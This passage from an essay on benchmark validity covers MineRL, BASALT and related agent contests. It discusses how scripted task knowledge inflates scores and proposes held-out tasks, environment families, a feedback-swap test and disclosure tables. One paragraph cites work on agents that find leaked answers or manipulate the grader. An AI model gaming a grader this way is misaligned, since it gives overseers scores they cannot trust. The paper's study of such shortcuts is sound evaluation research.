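The organizers had little trouble enforcing limits on frames, training days and file sizes. But a numerical limit can apply to the wrong quantity. For example, BASALT's cap on live feedback did not cover the images that KAIROS had labelled beforehand.

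People had to use judgment to apply rules about meaning, for example to decide whether sub-goals extracted from players' inventories counted as hand-written. In 2021, Kanervisto and colleagues contacted entrants to ask about doubtful code. Milani and colleagues consider this work the main drawback of strict rules, because organizers have to keep explaining what is allowed as well as checking whether entrants complied.

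No safeguard removed entrants' knowledge of the task's structure, because retraining, new textures and obfuscation all left the order of the stages unchanged. Leaving aside the disqualified entry of 2020, every winning team under MineRL's strict rules had divided the diamond task into stages.

Open rules avoided most arguments about what was legal, but they left readers to work out which methods had produced the winning scores. Five contests or tracks had open or nearly open rules: MineRL's intro track, the two BASALT contests, the NetHack Challenge and the PokéAgent Challenge. All five winners used a lot of task-specific knowledge. AutoAscend, the NetHack winner, used no learning, but the other four were hybrids, so "scripts beat learning" is a poor summary of the results. A leaderboard can't show which part of a hybrid produced its score.

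How much a scripted winner matters depends on the contest's purpose. It was a useful result in the NetHack contest, whose rankings compared scripts with neural networks, but a scripted winner was much less useful to BASALT's organizers.

### Held-out tasks

The REAL competition for simulated robots, run at NeurIPS 2019 like the first MineRL contest, relied on held-out tasks, which entrants don't know in advance. A robot arm stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects. It first has about 21 hours of simulated time to play with the objects, with no reward or goal. It then receives 50 goals, each a picture of where the objects should be, and has 50 seconds to achieve each one. An object in exactly the right place earns one point, and the score halves with every 5 centimetres of error.

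Entrants did not know the 50 goals, but they knew that all involved moving objects around a table. According to the rules on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* page, a person with this knowledge could easily write a reward for grasping and moving things. The rules made such entries ineligible to win, and a "Golden Rule" prohibited training on the scoring function itself. The organizers therefore still had to inspect code.

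Later experiments by two of the organizers and their colleagues show how much hand-written knowledge can help on held-out goals. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) tested agents with and without a scripted sweep, which lowers the closed gripper to the table, moves it in a straight line and returns it to its starting position. With the sweep, the agent only had to choose where the line began and ended. Without it, the agent had to set its joint angles directly. The experiments also tested a curiosity mechanism that favours actions likely to move something. These are the average scores with one object, where a perfect score is 1.

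| | With the scripted sweep | Direct control of the joints |
|---|---|---|
| With curiosity | 0.234 | 0.149 |
| Without curiosity | 0.222 | 0.139 |

The sweep added about 0.084 to the score, while curiosity, which is much closer to what the contest was meant to study, added about 0.011. Each score has a standard error of 0.005 to 0.007, so the gain from curiosity could be chance, but the sweep's gain is too large for that. The sweep helps with every goal because every goal requires pushing something. Held-out tasks don't block it, because they only block knowledge that helps with only some tasks.

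They can also make a contest too hard to be informative. *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) reports 75 subscribers but only six finalists. The REAL-X paper describes its own agents as the first to beat chance, and a contest can't rank methods if they all perform at about chance.

A BASALT contest with held-out tasks could use the four known tasks for practice and score agents on a fifth, such as building a bridge. Entrants would have to submit training code, and the organizers would supply recordings of people building bridges. A script for pouring water would then be useless, but one for levelling ground or placing a row of blocks might still help, so the fifth task should share as few steps as possible with the other four.

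*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small interactive games, takes the idea further. Its public games mainly demonstrate the format, and its private games are deliberately different. Researchers who test only on the public games have to limit their claims. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent with no hand-coded logic for particular games, but the agent was developed mostly on a single public game. The paper acknowledges that only the private set can directly test how well the approach generalizes. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games and interprets them as saturation of the public set only. Two of the models it tested came out after the games became public, so their training data may have included material about the games.

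An entrant can still write tools that suit the format, such as a program that helps an agent test its guesses about a game's rules. These tools are much less of a problem than a script for one game, because they have to work on games their author has never seen.

### Retraining in a second game

The second game that Guss and colleagues proposed adding to MineRL's retraining would make scripting harder but not impossible. If entrants knew the game in advance, they could write scripts for both games. Even if it were secret, they could use their Minecraft scripts whenever the picture looked like Minecraft and ordinary behavioural cloning otherwise. MineRL's obfuscation left the picture readable, so this check would be easy.

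The scoring rule could make this trick less useful. Suppose a scripted entry scores 0.9 of human performance in Minecraft and 0.2 in the other game, while a general method scores 0.5 in both. The scripted entry wins if the scores are averaged (0.55 to 0.50), but the general method wins if only the lower score counts (0.5 to 0.2). Under that rule, one bad training run can ruin a good entry's score, so the organizers would need several runs per game. Adding the second game would already double the amount of retraining.

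The second game should also have a different structure. If it too had a sequence of milestones, dividing the task into stages would help in both games, and the test would not show how much the score depended on that choice.

### Drawing test worlds from a family

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, described the underlying problem years before MineRL. Their example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The best policy is well known, so an "algorithm" that uses it from the start will beat every algorithm that learns. They call this environment overfitting, meaning that the designer has fitted the learning algorithm itself to the test.

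Their solution is to test agents on a family of environments $G = \langle \Theta, \mu \rangle$, where $\Theta$ is the set of possible environments and $\mu$ gives the probability of drawing each one. In one example, an agent has to keep a helicopter hovering in wind that differs from trial to trial. The designer can't build in the right response to the wind, so the agent has to adapt.

Whiteson and colleagues tested this with an agent that adjusts to the range of values it observes. In a single environment this ability is worthless, because the designer can look up the range beforehand. They made three families of environments by randomly rescaling, shifting and distorting what the agent observed, tuned their agents on 25 environments from each family, and tested them on 100 others. The adaptive agent beat one with a fixed range in all three families, and roughly matched a "cheater" that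 was given the correct range for every environment. Testing on a family of environments can therefore show the value of learning when testing on a single one would not.

MineRL began to build such a family. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition* shows the same scene in three sets of textures, for training, validation and the final test. In 2020, according to Guss and colleagues, the organizers also changed some of the game's dynamics. But entrants could still rely on Minecraft's broader mechanics. A stronger family would also vary the recipes and the order of the stages.

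Whiteson and colleagues distinguish between open and secret families. If the family is open, a scripter can write code for everything that varies. Suppose ten features of the game each have three possible settings. That makes 59,049 games, but a script that can handle each feature separately needs only 30 branches. A large family may therefore offer little protection against scripting unless the features affect one another.

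When the family of environments is secret, entrants see only a few samples from it. This gives better protection but requires a trusted third party to run the tests and keep the secret. That is practical in a contest, where everyone submits at about the same time, but much harder for a permanent benchmark like BEDD, whose test worlds are public.

Whiteson and colleagues also point out that averaging scores can mislead when environments have different scales. They suggest estimating how often one agent beats another in the same environment. By a crude count of such wins, obsidian would have ranked above KAIROS in BASALT 2021, because it scored higher on three of the four tasks. But the difference on the house task was mostly noise.

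### Recent guidance on agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) develop similar ideas for language-model agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which separates two conditions. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates success at the task. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A scripted waterfall can satisfy the first condition, since the raters did see a good waterfall, but it violates the second if the benchmark is meant to measure learning from human feedback.

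A review of ten popular benchmarks found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. One of them, τ-bench, includes impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and counts an agent as successful on them if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. BASALT needed a similar baseline, a fully scripted agent, to show how far someone could get without human feedback.

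The checklist also recommends checking outliers in trial runs, because an agent that succeeds only on difficult tasks may have found a shortcut. KAIROS's huge lead on the waterfall task, alongside ordinary scores on the other three, should prompt such a check.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose measuring the effect of a shortcut as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

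which is the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. They have in mind agents that find leaked answers or manipulate the grader, but the subtraction also works for scripts. In the invented example of Ash and Birch, Ash makes the waterfall in 36% of runs with its script and would manage 4% without it, a gap of 32 points. Birch, which has no script, has a gap of zero. Shao and colleagues also stress that an action can obey every rule and still invalidate a measurement, which is a good description of scripting in BASALT.

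*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing language models either by using one harness for all of them or by testing every combination of model and harness. It argues that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On one programming benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other in the same harness, while switching harnesses changed one model's score by 9.5 points.

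Other results make the harness and the model look about equally important. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark where changing the harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4. Such comparisons depend heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers include, and six models of similar ability will have similar scores. The case for disclosing the harness doesn't depend on which matters more. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that no harness was best for all ten models it tested.

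### Keep the code and change the feedback

A more direct test of learning from human feedback would change only what people ask for, as in the earlier example of the wooden and stone houses. The feedback-swap test below is a proposal, and its results are invented.

1. The organizers choose a second task with the same worlds, starting items and controls as the first. They keep it secret until entrants have submitted their training code.
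2. People provide the same kinds and amounts of feedback for both tasks.
3. The organizers run each training program from scratch on each set of feedback, without changing the code. If an agent reads a description of the task, they change that too.
4. Raters watch the resulting agents in unseen worlds, without knowing which feedback each agent received, and record which task it completed, if any.

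In the original waterfall task, an agent should climb, pour the water, move away and take a picture. The second task could be to pour the water at the foot of a hill, then climb the hill and take the picture looking down. This requires much the same skills in a different order.

In a scripted agent like the one KAIROS built in 2021, the navigation policy would learn from the new recordings and the classifier from new labels. But "at the top" would still mean the same thing, and the state machine would still start the pouring script there. The agent would use what it learned from the recordings to climb a hill, then make the same waterfall as before.

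An agent that learned the whole task from recordings, as obsidian's did, would be trained on examples of people emptying the bucket before they climbed. It might learn this badly, but its code would contain no instruction to pour at the top.

| Invented success rates | Scripted agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original feedback: completes the original task | 60% | 25% |
| Original feedback: completes the new task | 2% | 3% |
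| New feedback: completes the original task | 35% | 4% |
| New feedback: completes the new task | 3% | 20% |

The scripted agent would easily win the ordinary contest. To measure how well each agent follows the feedback, let $s_{ij}$ be how often an agent trained on feedback $i$ completes task $j$, with $A$ for the original and $B$ for the new one. The useful quantity is

$$\Delta = s_{BB} - s_{AB}$$

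This is 1 percentage point for the scripted agent and 17 for the learned one. The scripted agent's success at the original task fell from 60% to 35%, but that drop shouldn't count as following the feedback, because the new recordings may have made the agent worse at reaching a place where its script works.

With 100 test runs per agent, the 17-point difference would have a standard error of about 4 points. The organizers should also train several agents on each set of feedback, because results can vary a lot between training runs.

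This comparison remains valid for pretrained agents. An agent built on VPT may already be able to climb, but it has that skill under both sets of feedback, so the skill alone can't explain why its behaviour changes.

A low $\Delta$ could mean the new task is too hard, so the organizers should also test people and a simple behavioural cloning agent on both tasks. If the simple agent follows the new feedback and an entrant's agent doesn't, the difficulty of the task is unlikely to explain the entrant's low $\Delta$.

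Entrants could also prepare for the test by writing a library of scripts and training a network to choose among them. Such an agent would pass if the library contained the right behaviour. It would deserve credit for learning from feedback which script to use, but not for learning how to pour water.

Changing one detail at a time would help show what an agent has learned. For example, GoUp's agent might respond to new labels showing that people prefer houses on a different kind of ground, but recordings of people building round walls probably wouldn't change how it builds walls, because its wall-building macro is fixed.

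The test wouldn't take much work. Eighty new recordings of people making waterfalls would take about two hours of play. The larger tasks would be retraining each finalist again and providing up to ten more hours of live feedback for teams that use it.

A high $\Delta$ would show that the feedback affects what the agent does in Minecraft, but showing that the method works elsewhere would still require a second game.

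### What a benchmark report should disclose

Even without new tests, better reporting would make scores easier to interpret.

| What to report | Details |
|---|---|
| Engineering time | Hours spent on each task, separate from hours spent on shared code |
| Human feedback | Kind, amount and hours of work, including labels made before training |
| Task-specific code | Every hand-written behaviour, what triggers it and how often it ran in the test |
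| Other hand-made choices | Actions, inputs, rewards, label categories and stages chosen for the task |
| Ablations | Scores without each major part, and the score of an agent with only the scripts |
| Selection | Number of training runs and submissions behind the reported score |
| Harness, if there is one | Prompts, tools, memory and every human intervention during a run |

Engineering time helps readers estimate how much work a new task would take. Two methods can reach the same score with two hours of recordings each, even though one needs no new code and the other needs three weeks of scripting.

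Recording when each script runs is practical, as Piterbarg and colleagues showed with AutoAscend. But readers also need the ablations, because the share of actions that come from scripts can be misleading. A script for a single key press, such as pouring the water, can decide whether an attempt succeeds.

Organizers should disclose their own contributions too. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve an agent's harness, acknowledges that the starting harness it supplies already contains task-specific knowledge. It suggests testing models with starting harnesses of varying completeness. A contest that supplies a pretrained policy or working baseline could similarly publish the unmodified agent's score.

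*Automating ML for Science* (2026) is an example of such reporting. It applies Zhu and colleagues' checklist to its own benchmark, which tests whether agents can improve machine learning models used in science. It reports how much results vary between runs and compares the agents with simple tuning of the existing models' settings, so readers can see whether the agents did better than tuning alone. It also names its main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

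Organizers can check some of these disclosures by reading code and rerunning experiments, but they can't check how many hours entrants spent. Entrants may forget the number or have a reason to understate it. Rough categories, such as under a day, under a week or longer, would be easier to report honestly and would still distinguish an afternoon of scripting from a month of it. It would also help if the figures didn't affect the ranking, as with the lists the PokéAgent organizers collected.
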